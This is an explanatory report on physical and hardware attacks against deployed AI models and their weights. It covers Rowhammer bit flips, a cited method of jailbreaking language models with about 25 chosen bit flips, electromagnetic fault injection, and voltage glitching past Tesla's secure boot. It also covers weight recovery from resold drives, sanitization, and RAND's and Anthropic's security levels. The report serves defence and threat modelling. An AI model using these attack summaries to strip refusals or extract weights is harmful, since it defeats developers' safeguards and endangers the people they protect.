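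The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports this result for four cards, but the researchers could turn on ECC only for the A6000, because they rented the others from a cloud provider that doesn't offer the option. They found no bit flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tried or on cards with HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs. According to OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), Nvidia updated its guidance in August, and the attack has no CVE.

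The victim will soon notice if bit flips ruin a model's accuracy, but more carefully chosen flips could have subtler effects. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper that Lin and colleagues cite, describes jailbreaking language models (getting past their refusals) with at most 25 chosen bit flips. Someone who can write to an unprotected model file doesn't need this precision, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing and save the new weights over the old ones.

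### Electromagnetic faults on edge hardware

The closest recent evidence about physical access comes from Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. They studied the same plug-in chip that Won and colleagues had used in their cold boot attack. They removed its casing, placed a small coil over the chip and fired single electromagnetic pulses at it while it classified images.

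At one sensitive spot, the researchers ran 256 trials for each combination of three models and two pulse timings. In 18% to 31% of the trials, accuracy fell from over 70% to below 5% and stayed there until they reloaded the model. The stick kept returning answers and reported no error. Results were similar whether the pulse came while the stick was running the model or a second earlier, when the model was loaded but the stick was idle. A check at loading would have passed because the damage occurred afterward.

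Some of the damaged models gave every picture the same label, which is easy to notice. Others still used about 350 different labels, down from about 640, and produced outputs in the normal numerical range, so a program that checked only for values outside that range would have missed the damage.

The attack was hard to aim and conspicuous. The researchers ran about 16,000 trials while searching for good settings, and 12% to 40% of pulses at the chosen spot crashed the stick. They presented the work mainly as a study of reliability. They damaged the models at random and didn't make any of them give an answer chosen by the attacker.

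In *The Weight of a Bit*, the same researchers tested how much the number format matters. They put weights in a 4 MB memory chip, fired one pulse at it, and ran the damaged models on a separate computer. On average, the pulse changed 6% to 8% of the bits in every format. Models with floating-point weights lost almost all their accuracy, but VGG-11 with 8-bit integer weights still scored around 70%, about its normal level.

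Integer weights protect against random damage with little overhead, but they help less against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip. Breier and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which about 13 chosen bit flips reduced a network with integer weights to almost zero accuracy.

### The Tesla driving computer

Faults can also defeat the checks meant to keep altered software off a device. In 2023, researchers at TU Berlin did this to two computers in Tesla cars.

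Hackaday (2023) reported that researchers disturbed the voltage of the AMD security processor in Tesla's infotainment system and could then run their own code. They also attacked Autopilot, the computer that runs Tesla's driver assistance. According to their abstract, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), a similar voltage fault gave them root access, meaning full control of the operating system. They extracted code, user data and a key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla.

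The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* says that the tools cost a few hundred euros and that the researchers bought a circuit board from a scrap dealer. Notebookcheck reports that they also activated a hidden "Elon mode", which gives the user more control over the car's features.

*Glitching AP4*, a later talk by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues about Tesla's next driving computer, explained how the attack gets past secure boot. When the computer starts, a security processor runs code built into the chip. That code reads Tesla's root certificate from a separate memory chip and compares its hash with a stored value. If they match, the processor uses the certificate to check the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.

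The researchers replaced the certificate with their own and briefly lowered the processor's voltage during start-up. When the timing was right, the processor accepted the false certificate, and every later check then approved software the researchers had signed. This worked in 292 of 60,083 attempts. Because the equipment made 33 attempts a second, the attack succeeded about every six seconds on average.

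The attack on the newer computer was mostly the same as before, and the researchers noted "no new mitigations". Tesla introduced that computer in 2023, the year of the first talks, so the lack of new mitigations does not show how Tesla responded to them. The researchers could extract the key that encrypts the driving model's weights, but the chip's root key seemed to be safe. They advised designers to keep keys in dedicated hardware slots whenever possible.

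Their results concern access to the computer, and they did not report altering the driving models. But a person with root access could try to change the software around those models, which is one reason the start-up check matters.

### What the defences miss

Secure boot stops someone from running altered software by installing it and restarting the device. It doesn't stop an attacker from inducing a fault that disrupts the check, as in the Tesla attack. Designers can make such attacks harder by repeating the check, so that one well-timed fault isn't enough. Secure boot also covers only the software in its verification chain, which may end at the operating system and leave the model file and system prompt unchecked.

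Signed weights can fill part of that gap. The developer signs the model's hash with a private key, and the device verifies the signature before loading the model. An attacker can edit the file but can't produce a valid signature for the edited version. As with a published hash, an attacker who controls the loading software can bypass the check. Unless the device also checks the version, an attacker may also be able to install an old model with a known weakness, because the developer's signature on it is still valid. Checking the signature at loading also can't detect changes caused by a later pulse.

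The remaining option is to run checks while the device is operating. Kučerák and colleagues suggest a watchdog that notices when the device stops responding, a reference image with a known correct answer, and a vote among repeated runs. A reference image would usually reveal a collapse in accuracy but not a backdoor, because a backdoored model would classify the image correctly. A vote can fail if every run uses the same corrupted weights, because the wrong answers may agree. Another check would be to hash the weights in memory at intervals, but Intel's stick has no published interface for reading its memory. Reloading the model regularly would be simpler, and reloading repaired the lasting damage in every case the researchers observed.

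On graphics cards, administrators can monitor the count of errors that ECC corrects, because a sudden rise may indicate a Rowhammer attack. Lin and colleagues warn in the GPUThor paper that this count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone opened the case. A seal would have shown that the stick's casing had been removed, for example, but not what happened next. Legitimate repairs also break the seal, while a software attack such as GPUHammer would leave it intact. Above all, a seal helps only if someone inspects it and cares about what they find. An airline might do this for the equipment in its cockpits, but nobody does it for a smart speaker in its owner's kitchen.

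### When the owner makes the change

These defences mostly treat anyone who changes the software as an attacker, even when that person owns the device. Werling, Kühnapfel and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking an Electric Vehicle in 2023*, list some ordinary reasons for modifying a car: curiosity, replacing its software, and activating features that the maker has locked. Repair is another. Hackaday pointed out that the key from the infotainment system could let a mechanic move a car's identity to a replacement computer without Tesla's help. The key could also help someone disguise a stolen part.

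Whether these modifications are lawful depends on the country and the purpose, and the hardware can't distinguish lawful changes from unlawful ones. Its protections can also obstruct people with a good reason to inspect the device. The Autopilot researchers noted that the security that keeps competitors from getting Tesla's code and models also keeps crash investigators from getting camera recordings and sensor data.

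An owner's changes to their own device can still cause harm. Replacing a laptop's assistant with a different model may cost the maker some revenue, but disabling a car's driver monitoring endangers other people on the road. In the GPUThor study, repeated memory errors made an A6000 eligible for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy within 18 hours, so an owner could commit fraud by deliberately wearing out a working card. A threat model that lists modification by the owner as an attack should therefore specify who the change would harm.

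Which safeguards can work depends on whether the person who controls the device wants the model left unaltered. A scam detector on a phone protects the owner, who wants it to keep running and would welcome a warning that someone had altered it. A filter that stops the owner from generating certain images restricts the same person who holds the device, decides whether to install updates and would have to inspect any seal. A company that runs a licensed model on its own server has similar control. Its contract may require it to keep the developer's filter switched on, but the developer may never find out if the company removes it.

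Developers have some options that don't rely on the owner's goodwill. They can require attestation before a device connects to an online service, although this gives them no control over features that work offline. They can also keep the most dangerous capabilities out of the model they ship and offer them only from their own servers, where they control the filter.

Manufacturers could also let owners modify the device openly. Some Android phones let their owners turn off the start-up check, then display a warning each time the phone starts. A carmaker could similarly allow changes but keep a record of them for safety inspectors. This would suit hobbyists and repairers, who have little to hide, but it wouldn't restrain an owner who wants to keep a modification secret. A safeguard that protects other people would therefore still need support from outside the device.

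## Resale, loss, disposal and retirement

Owners eventually part with their hardware, sometimes by accident. An office sells an old server, or someone leaves a phone in a taxi. Whoever gets the device next has plenty of time to examine it and may find much more on it than the model.

### What stays on the hardware

In *Amazon Echo Dot or the Reverberating Secrets of IoT Devices*, for example, Giese and Noubir (2021) took apart a third-generation Echo Dot, a smart speaker released in 2018. The system files, which a factory reset leaves in place, included general models for recognising the wake word. Among the user's files they found voice models that could differ between owners, along with Wi-Fi passwords, account tokens and logs.

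A company's AI server may hold all of these kinds of data and more.

| What remains | Example | Whom disclosure mostly harms |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model file, or a copy that the software made of it | Developer |
| Fine-tuned additions | An adapter trained on a law firm's contracts | Customer |
| Stored conversations | Prompts and replies | The people who used the model |
| Retrieval data | Documents the model searches, and their index | Customer |
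| Credentials | Passwords, account tokens and keys | Whoever owns the systems they open |
| Logs | Records of requests, errors and connections | Users and customer |
| Backups | Older copies of anything above, often on another drive | The same people as for the original |

Once the hardware has gone, the company can cancel the credentials, but it can't cancel a document or a set of weights.

"Retirement" can refer to several events, often years apart. An owner retires a device by selling or scrapping it. A technician retires a storage medium by replacing a failing drive in a server that stays in use. A developer retires a model version by no longer offering it, although copies may remain on customers' machines. A vendor retires its support by ending updates, while the device and its model keep working. Someone has to wipe a discarded drive, but the danger after support ends comes from flaws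 that nobody will fix. The disposal provision of ETSI's EN 304 223 mainly covers retiring a model or a whole system.

### Clear, purge and destroy

The main American guidance on wiping hardware is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88, 2025). The July 2025 draft of Revision 2, which NIST finalized in September, describes three methods, each of which defeats a particular kind of attacker.

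Clear replaces the data in every location that the user can address, normally by overwriting it. This protects against someone who tries to recover the data through the device's ordinary interface. For phones and office machines that offer no way to overwrite their storage, a factory reset counts as clearing as long as the user can't retrieve the data through that interface afterwards.

Purge makes data recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but may leave the medium reusable. It usually relies on dedicated drive commands that reach areas ordinary writing does not. The owner has to trust that the drive's maker implemented those commands properly.

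Destroy methods, such as melting and incineration, protect against data recovery in a laboratory and also leave the medium unable to store data. NIST warns that bending a drive or shooting a hole through it may leave parts readable in a laboratory. NIST's draft also advises against shredding or pulverising media that held anything but the least sensitive data, since both can become ineffective as media get denser and harder.

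NIST bases the choice of sanitization method on how confidential the information is rather than on the type of medium. A frontier developer's secret weights would presumably call for purging or destruction, because a thief who wanted them could afford to have the data recovered in a laboratory. The weights of a published model such as Gemma don't need that protection, but conversations stored on the same drive might.

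A developer whose model runs in a partner's cloud can't physically destroy the partner's drives. The draft notes that cloud storage customers have no direct access to the physical media, and that destroying an encryption key may be their only option.

The final version of SP 800-88 leaves most technical detail to other documents. According to NIST's announcement, it refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications or a standard approved by their own organisation. A hosting contract that promises only to "follow SP 800-88" therefore doesn't specify which method will be used or which standard will govern it. The developer would do better to name both.

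### Why deleted files survive on flash memory

Phones, USB sticks and solid-state drives use flash memory, which can't rewrite data in place. As Giese and Noubir explain, flash stores data in pages and can write only to an empty page. It can empty pages only by erasing a whole block, which may contain 64 to 256 pages, and each erasure wears the block out a little.

When software changes a file, the memory's controller writes the new version somewhere else and marks the old page as invalid. This technique, called wear levelling, makes the memory last longer, but the old contents remain until the controller erases the block that holds them.

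Overwriting a model's file doesn't reliably remove its weights from a drive, because the user can't choose which physical page the controller writes to. Drives also have spare capacity. In NIST's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, but the user can address only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold 31 copies of a 4 GB model, and overwriting every location the user can address might miss them all.

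Giese and Noubir tested whether formatting and overwriting remove data from the type of chip in the Echo Dot. They wrote files containing a recognisable pattern, formatted the user's part of the memory, and then wrote random data to it in batches of 200 files. They read the raw chip after each batch, found that erased data lasted a long time, and concluded that neither method reliably removes it. The controller cleared invalid blocks over hours while the chip sat idle. Someone selling a speaker will probably unplug it soon after the reset, leaving the controller little time to clear them.

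Data left on a device after deletion is a greater risk for a password than for a model. A password fits in one page, so a buyer can recover it from a single surviving copy. A 4 GB model fills about 7,600 blocks (at 2,048 bytes per page and 256 pages per block), and a buyer would need nearly all of them. All the blocks might still be there just after someone deletes the file. After months of further use, the buyer would more likely find fragments, and it is doubtful that these would make up a working model.

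Old data can also turn up in new products. Schneider, Lautner and colleagues examined 614 USB drives sold as new and recovered earlier users' data from 75 of them, just over 12% (*In Search of Lost Data*, 2025). They did the study because of what they had learned about China's second-hand chip market. When a company throws away a broken device, the memory chip may still be reused.

### Destroying the key

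If a drive has only ever held encrypted data, the owner can destroy the key instead of finding and erasing every copy of the data. This is called cryptographic erasure.

Suppose a drive holds 4 GB of weights encrypted with a 256-bit key. Destroying that 32-byte key makes all 4 GB unreadable. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. If the encryption has no flaw, a machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right key.

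Overwriting a terabyte can take hours, but NIST's draft says that cryptographic erasure typically takes a fraction of a second. It also makes the copies left behind by wear levelling unreadable, because they are encrypted.

Erasing a key doesn't protect the weights if a copy of the key survives. NIST's draft warns about keys that have been backed up or placed in escrow (left with a third party for safekeeping). Sharing a key among customers creates the same problem. If a developer sends 1,000 hospitals the same encrypted file and key, and one hospital erases its key and sells its server, the buyer can still read the weights with a key from any of the other 999. A thief with access to another hospital's machine might be able to copy the model there instead, but a 32-byte key is much easier to smuggle out than 4 GB of weights.

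Cryptographic erasure also fails if a decrypted copy of the model remains. AI software may convert a model to suit a particular processor and save the result to disk. If only the original file was encrypted, destroying its key leaves the converted copy readable. Self-encrypting drives reduce this risk because they encrypt nearly everything that software writes to them, and users can't turn the encryption off. The draft also says not to rely on cryptographic erasure if the owner turned on encryption after storing sensitive data, since unencrypted remnants may still be on the drive.

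The key itself may be on flash memory, where an old copy could survive deletion. A self-encrypting drive can directly address the place where it stores its keys, but encryption software often can't, which is one reason the draft is wary of relying on software encryption alone. Giese and Noubir, by contrast, recommend encrypting users' data on the Echo Dot and think that reconstructing a deleted key would be impossible or very unlikely. That is probably good enough for a speaker, but an attacker might be willing to spend laboratory time looking for the key to valuable weights.

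A developer that releases decryption keys from its own server keeps a copy of them there, so the weights on a discarded drive are only as safe as that server. The developer could encrypt each installation's weights with a separate key and destroy that key when the contract ends. This would work only if the customer's machine hadn't saved the key or the decrypted weights.

### What buyers found on second-hand equipment

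Giese and Noubir bought 86 used Echo Dots between July 2019 and November 2020, from eBay sellers in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands and from local flea markets. They report that the owners had not reset 61% of them. Their results table lists 57 of the 86, or 66%, as not reset, and the difference may come from how they counted broken speakers.

All 13 speakers sold as broken still held their data. An owner can't reset a speaker that won't turn on, but most of these had only a faulty power supply or connector, so the memory was intact. Some owners of working speakers may have mistakenly thought they had completed a reset, as the researchers themselves did. A reset required holding a button for 25 seconds, but the light turned orange after 10 to 15 seconds, and letting go then only put the speaker into Wi-Fi setup.

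The researchers recovered traces of data even from speakers that owners had properly reset. They found none on six refurbished speakers from Amazon, which looked unused.

The researchers also tested what a buyer could do with a speaker that still had its data, using speakers they had set up themselves. They extracted the Wi-Fi password, created a network with the same name and password, and connected the speaker to it. The speaker gave the owner's name, controlled smart-home devices and could place orders. The tools for extracting data from a speaker that no one had reset cost less than $100. For ethical and legal reasons, they didn't check whether the speakers they had bought still had access to strangers' accounts.

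Companies have made similar mistakes. The security company ESET (2023) bought 18 used corporate routers. It excluded one that didn't work and counted a mirrored pair as one, leaving 16. Nine of the 16 held configuration data that identified the previous owner. According to SecurityWeek's *Enterprises Exposed to Hacker Attacks Due to Failure to Wipe Discarded Routers*, only five of the routers had been properly wiped.

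ESET found that eight of the nine routers held keys for communicating with other routers and two held customer data. All nine held credentials for private network connections or hashed passwords. A used router costs a few hundred dollars, while criminals pay around $2,800 on average for access to a corporate network, according to figures ESET cites from the security company KELA. A few of the previous owners had paid a contractor to wipe or destroy the equipment, so a contract alone doesn't show that the contractor did the work.

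AI devices will probably have the same problems with forgotten resets and careless contractors, because these problems have little to do with what a device is for. A used AI server could also hold credentials for the developer's key server or the customer's document store. But neither study looked for model weights. A buyer would recover less from a device that encrypts its user data, which the Echo Dot didn't do. ESET's sample was too small to show how often companies fail to wipe their routers.

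No one appears to have published a similar study of second-hand AI servers. The closest evidence on AI products comes from Rabbit (2024), which disclosed that early units of its r1, a pocket AI assistant, stored the assistant's replies and the data that paired the device with its owner's account. The r1 had no factory reset until July 2024, so a buyer or thief who got past its software restrictions could have read those files and possibly the owner's online journal. Rabbit said it had no indication that anyone had done so. It added a reset option and stopped the pairing data from giving access to the journal. The second change also helps owners who had already sold their r1 without resetting it.

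A study of used AI servers would be timely, because owners have more reason to sell. Resource Recycling (2026), a trade publication, reported that average resale values for servers rose by 328% at one group of facilities and 417% at another. It attributed this to a shortage of ordinary memory after manufacturers switched production to the kind used for AI, and said buyers also wanted high-capacity drives. Older AI chips keep their value too. Fortune (2025) cited analysts who expect buyers to keep wanting them for running models, which often doesn't need the latest hardware.

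A graphics card's working memory will have lost any weights long before the card reaches a buyer, so the main risk is weights left on the server's drives. High drive prices make destroying them more expensive for the seller. Purging a drive keeps it saleable, but the seller has to do it properly.

Phones reach the second-hand market in far larger numbers. *Opportunities and Challenges in Securely Reusing and Repurposing Mobile Devices* (2026) cites an estimate that people discard five billion smartphones a year, many of which still work. The paper favours reuse for environmental reasons but notes that researchers have barely studied how longer use affects the phones' hardware security.

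### Lost and stolen hardware

Someone who loses a device has no chance to wipe it first. This is a concern for armed forces that run models on drones or vehicles an enemy could capture. There appears to be no well-documented public case of anyone recovering model weights from captured military equipment or a stolen device, so the argument for taking this risk seriously rests on what an attacker could do with the hardware.

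A remote wipe works only if the device receives the command. An Echo Dot, for example, must be online to carry out a reset ordered from Amazon's app or website. A thief who wants the data can keep the device offline or take out the storage. The command is still worth sending, since many phone thieves just want to sell the phone, but the owner shouldn't assume it worked.

NIST's draft mentions destroying the encryption key as a quick way to wipe a lost mobile device remotely. It recommends combining this with another method unless the organisation is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy. The owner of a missing phone usually can't apply another method.

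Owners can change or revoke a device's credentials without having access to the device. The security company Rapid7 (2025) advises people who can't reset a device to change their Wi-Fi name, Wi-Fi password and account password. Similarly, a company that loses an AI server can block the server's access to databases and stop releasing decryption keys to it. Blocking access protects documents stored elsewhere, but not those saved on the server. Withholding the key protects encrypted weights only if the thief doesn't already have it, as when the server was switched off and kept no copy.

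A designer can set a device to erase its own key after a period offline. This might defeat a patient thief who leaves the device running, but a thief who cuts the power may stop the timer. The device could also require a key from the developer's server every time it starts, which protects it well if someone steals it while it is off. But a device that restarts without a connection, such as a drone out of radio contact, would then have no model, as with a short lease on the weights. A short offline limit has a similar drawback, because the device may erase its key even if nobody has stolen the device.

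### Models that outlive their support

A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it, after which its flaws no longer affect users of the service. A copy on a customer's device may keep running for years after the developer stops supporting it.

Older network equipment has a similar problem. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers* describes a 2026 study in which a team led by Hui Jun Tay tested dozens of known attacks on 3,569 versions of the software for 566 router and camera models. The team found 422 previously unreported combinations of device and attack. They estimated that over a million devices on the internet may be vulnerable even with the manufacturer's latest software. Manufacturers no longer supported many of the vulnerable products.

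Published fixes can make this worse, because when researchers disclose a flaw in one product, attackers can look for it in others that share the same code. An owner who checks the official list of affected models may wrongly conclude that theirs is safe. Tay says people may not know that support for a device has expired, because the device displays no warning.

Tay's team didn't study AI models, but app makers also reuse one another's components, and Sun and colleagues found one protected model in 81 Android apps. If someone published a way to fool that model, an app whose maker had gone out of business would remain exposed. The same applies to a language model when people discover a prompt that gets past its refusals. The developer can retrain later versions, but an unsupported device will still have the old weights. The software that loads the model and any filter around it will also stop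 receiving fixes.

Even on a supported device, updates can't fix every flaw. Allan's *Going Down a Rabbit Hole to Jailbreak the R1* reports that the r1's start-up code contains a flaw that Rabbit can't repair, and advises owners to reset the device before selling it or throwing it away.

A developer could make the model stop working when support ends, but few customers would accept that in a hearing aid or a factory inspection system. The developer could instead turn off the model's network access and leave the offline features running. This would keep out remote attackers, but not someone with physical access. The developer could also publish the date support ends before the sale, so that buyers know how long they can rely on updates.

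### Keeping weights after retirement

Sanitising hardware is meant to remove old copies of a model's weights, but a developer may have good reasons to keep the weights of a model it no longer offers. On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment also covers models that it deploys for significant internal use from then on.

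Anthropic wants to be able to make past models available again. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (February 2026) also lists downsides of retiring a model, including losses for users who value it, limits on research, and possible risks to AI safety and model welfare. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

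Anthropic still offers some access to Opus 3, but The Decoder reports that this is an exception and that the company has made no similar commitment for future models. Its general promise is only to keep the weights of retired models, so each retirement adds another set to protect. An independent tracker, *Anthropic models*, lists at least six other Claude models as retired and archived.

Other large developers don't appear to have published an equivalent promise. When Anthropic announced its commitment, the commentator Zvi (2025) wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the steps went beyond anything he had seen elsewhere. Other companies may well keep their old weights without saying so. Such a promise matters little for openly published models, because anyone who downloaded a copy can preserve it.

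Preservation and disposal are largely compatible. Anthropic can keep its promise to preserve the model with a few archived copies while its partners wipe every drive that ever held it. An archive is also easier to guard than a live service because it doesn't have to serve customers or stay connected to a network, and few employees need access to it.

The developer should encrypt the archive with a different key from the one used for the copies on partners' drives. If the archive and the drives shared a key, destroying it would make the archive unreadable, and keeping it would leave the cryptographic erasure of the drives incomplete. Losing the archive's key would also erase the model as thoroughly as a deliberate wipe. Extra copies of the key guard against loss but give thieves more places to steal it from. One compromise is to divide the key among several people so that, say, any three of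 five can reconstruct it.

Anthropic's promise, as worded, doesn't obviously cover adapters that customers train, such as one a bank trained on its own records. The bank may want every copy deleted when its contract ends, and the promise doesn't seem to prevent that. The contract would need to cover backups, or an old adapter could survive in them.

The commitment also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. Zvi points out that this leaves the weights at risk if the company closes, and suggests arranging for someone else to take them over until they are safe to release. Without such an arrangement, a liquidator could decide what happens to the archive, and liquidators usually sell a company's assets to the highest bidder.

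## What frontier developers' threat models include

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have to decide which of these events they will try to prevent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), written partly to help them, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the study, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. Most of the attacks have happened before. RAND also included a few that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, or that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

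Seven of the 38 involve unauthorised physical access. The table lists them, with an assessment of whether a hostile customer who owns the server would need each one to copy the model.

| RAND's physical attack | Would a customer who owns the server need it? |
|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | No, the customer already has it |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | No, the customer can attach equipment openly |
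| Physical access to devices in other locations | Possibly, if another device holds a key or password |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | No, the customer controls the locks and cameras |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | Yes, if a trusted execution environment protects the weights |
| Armed break-in | No |
| Military takeover | No |

The main obstacle left for this customer is the hardware's resistance to attack, which Intel and AMD decline to guarantee against someone with an interposer.

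RAND places some other relevant attacks outside its physical category. It lists side channels under access to data and networks, and bribery under human intelligence. A discarded drive that still holds a model would best fit "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which RAND classes as a way of bypassing the main security system. A developer who consulted only the physical category could easily overlook the risks of disposal.

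The RAND study covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND acknowledges that a model's integrity matters too but leaves it out, so a developer could follow all of the study's advice without considering how someone might alter a deployed model.

### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and skill. With the experts' help, it scored how feasible each attack is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is a rough estimate of the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. It also reflects whether the attackers would be willing to try, given the cost and risk. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attackers closer to the weights, even if they need other attacks to get them.

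RAND uses these scores to decide when a defence is necessary, generally introducing it at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it prevents. For example, if a physical attack scored 1 for criminal gangs and 3 for leading intelligence agencies, the defence against it would first appear at SL4. RAND found eight attacks that are probably infeasible for the three weaker attacker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones.

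The experts disagreed more about physical access than about ordinary hacking, and more about states than about weaker attackers. RAND suspects that its estimates are generally too low, because the public never hears about most advanced operations.

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists the main physical and hardware measures from RAND's overview of the first four levels.

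| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical and hardware measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Cloud providers' data centres |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guarded data centres, logged visitors, reporting of lost or stolen devices |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices, dedicated devices for weights, tests of physical security |
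| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | More guarding, logs of all access, no other devices near the weights, protection from eavesdropping, confidential computing when available |

SL5 is for systems that can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

Ranking attackers by resources alone works well for outsiders, who have to get into the building before they can touch the hardware. It would underestimate a mid-sized company that has its own server. Such a company has far fewer resources than an intelligence agency, but it may have months alone with the hardware, and interposers are cheap.

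RAND lists on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, as one of five environments where models need protection. But in calling for guards and sweeps at SL3, it assumes that whoever runs the building is on the developer's side.

The overview of the first three levels mentions disposal of printed materials at SL2 but has no separate item for drives. SL3 calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent. That standard, which covers the protection of sensitive US government information held by contractors, requires organisations to sanitise or destroy storage media before disposal or release for reuse. A developer that follows SL3 should therefore wipe or destroy drives it no longer needs, but its staff would have to look in another document to learn this.

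SL3 also restricts weights to centrally managed storage, which should make it easier for a developer to identify the drives that have held a model and wipe them at disposal.

RAND says the levels are a starting point for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime. A developer that claims to have reached "SL3" therefore needs to explain what it did and who checked.

### Work towards SL5

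In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that is working on SL5. She leads it with Phil Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. They aimed to make it possible for American AI companies to deploy SL5 within three years, by about May 2028. The companies would still have to decide whether to pay for it.

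RAND has since applied its approach to the methods and design knowledge behind AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) points out that these are harder to contain than weights, because someone may be able to pass them on in a short conversation or pick them up from a screen. The study identifies 44 ways to steal them and defines five matching security levels.

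Brief physical access is a more serious threat when research ideas need protection as well as weights. A visitor can't memorize a terabyte of weights, but they might remember an idea that took a research team months to find, and searching bags for drives won't stop that. A retired research computer may also need careful wiping even if it never held weights, since its documents and source code could be valuable to a competitor.

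### Anthropic's plans for ASL-3

In 2024, RAND noted that AI companies' voluntary safety policies often named the attackers a model should be secure against, but did not yet include concrete plans for stopping them. Anthropic has since published some of its plans and revised its list of attackers. Its choices don't show which attackers OpenAI, Google or any other developer includes in its threat model.

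Anthropic calls its graded protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It applies ASL-3 to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published a non-binding outline of the security it planned for ASL-3. The table compares this outline with RAND's overview of SL1 to SL3.

| Subject | RAND, SL1 to SL3 | Anthropic's October 2024 plans |
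|---|---|---|
| Entry to buildings | Guards or locks, logged visitors, sweeps for intruders | Sweeps for intruders and tests of physical security |
| Hidden devices | Routine sweeps | Regular sweeps with specialised equipment |
| Partner staff | Reviews of suppliers' security | Not stated |
| Customer-held hardware | On-premises deployment counts as an environment to protect | Not stated |
| Tampering with weights | Outside the study's focus | Not stated, though there are checks on software packages |
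| Disposal of drives | Covered through NIST SP 800-171 | Not stated |

Anthropic may have had a control even where it is marked "Not stated". The company described its outline as high-level and said it had withheld sensitive details to avoid helping attackers. Customers may be able to get more information privately, but outsiders can't hold Anthropic to a measure it hasn't announced.

The plans also included requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it reported that the security measures protected weights against "non-state threat actors". It said the measures included limits on how fast data could leave its network, but these limits don't restrain someone with physical access to the machines.

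### The insider exclusion

In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set the ASL-3 standard. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

The policy classed insiders as sophisticated if they had persistent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, and as basic otherwise. ASL-3 covered only basic insiders, so it was not meant to stop the employees best placed to steal a model.

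Anthropic's ASL-3 is therefore weaker against insiders than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, including disgruntled employees. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND considers them one of the biggest risks for a system at only SL2.

Anthropic's choice is defensible. Few people should have this kind of access, and a company can vet and monitor them. If the main worry is a small terrorist group, a defence that stops most outside attackers may achieve a lot without stopping a trusted engineer. But this argument requires the number of trusted people to stay small, and the footnote did not make clear who counts as trusted.

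### Whether a partner's technician is an insider

Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude, so their staff can physically reach machines that process its weights. Read literally, the footnote could class those staff as sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 is not meant to stop. But many readers would take "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic. On that reading, a cloud company's staff could belong to a "corporate espionage team", which the policy listed among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop.

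After Microsoft began offering Claude, critics argued publicly that a cloud company's executives could send a team to the servers and help it avoid supervision, and that a competent team could then extract the weights. If so, Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The critics objected that Anthropic had promised protection from a class of attackers and seemed unable to provide it, though they did not think such a theft was likely.

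Anthropic staff replied that the company applied ASL-3 to all its cloud environments and that the May 2025 change had put the critics' scenario out of scope. One of them later described the exclusion more narrowly, defining sophisticated insiders as people with authorised access to the weights themselves. By this account, partner employees who could touch the machines but lacked that authorisation were in scope, and the staff member had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. The staff member added that the judgement wasn't theirs to make and that they didn't know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. The two sides never agreed on whether Anthropic was meeting its standard.

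The narrower account of who is out of scope makes Anthropic's promise much stronger because it leaves technicians in scope. Either the weights have to be safe from someone who can open the server, or the building's security has to stop that person from trying.

AWS designed its Nitro system to keep its own administrators out of customers' data, but keeping out a technician who can use instruments on the hardware is a separate problem. Anthropic has described a design called Confidential Inference, in which data stays encrypted except where a server processes it, and attestation controls which software may use the keys. Because only the server that runs the model needs the decrypted weights, there would be far fewer places to steal them, as long as the attestation keys stayed secret.

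A cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk prosecution and the loss of its other customers' trust, so Anthropic could sensibly exclude theft ordered by the cloud company's executives as unlikely. A bribed technician is a more realistic concern, because a technician has much less to lose than the company does, and RAND's list of attacks includes bribery. A threat model that treats these cases separately could exclude theft ordered by executives and still cover bribed technicians.

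### Roadmap goals and physical controls

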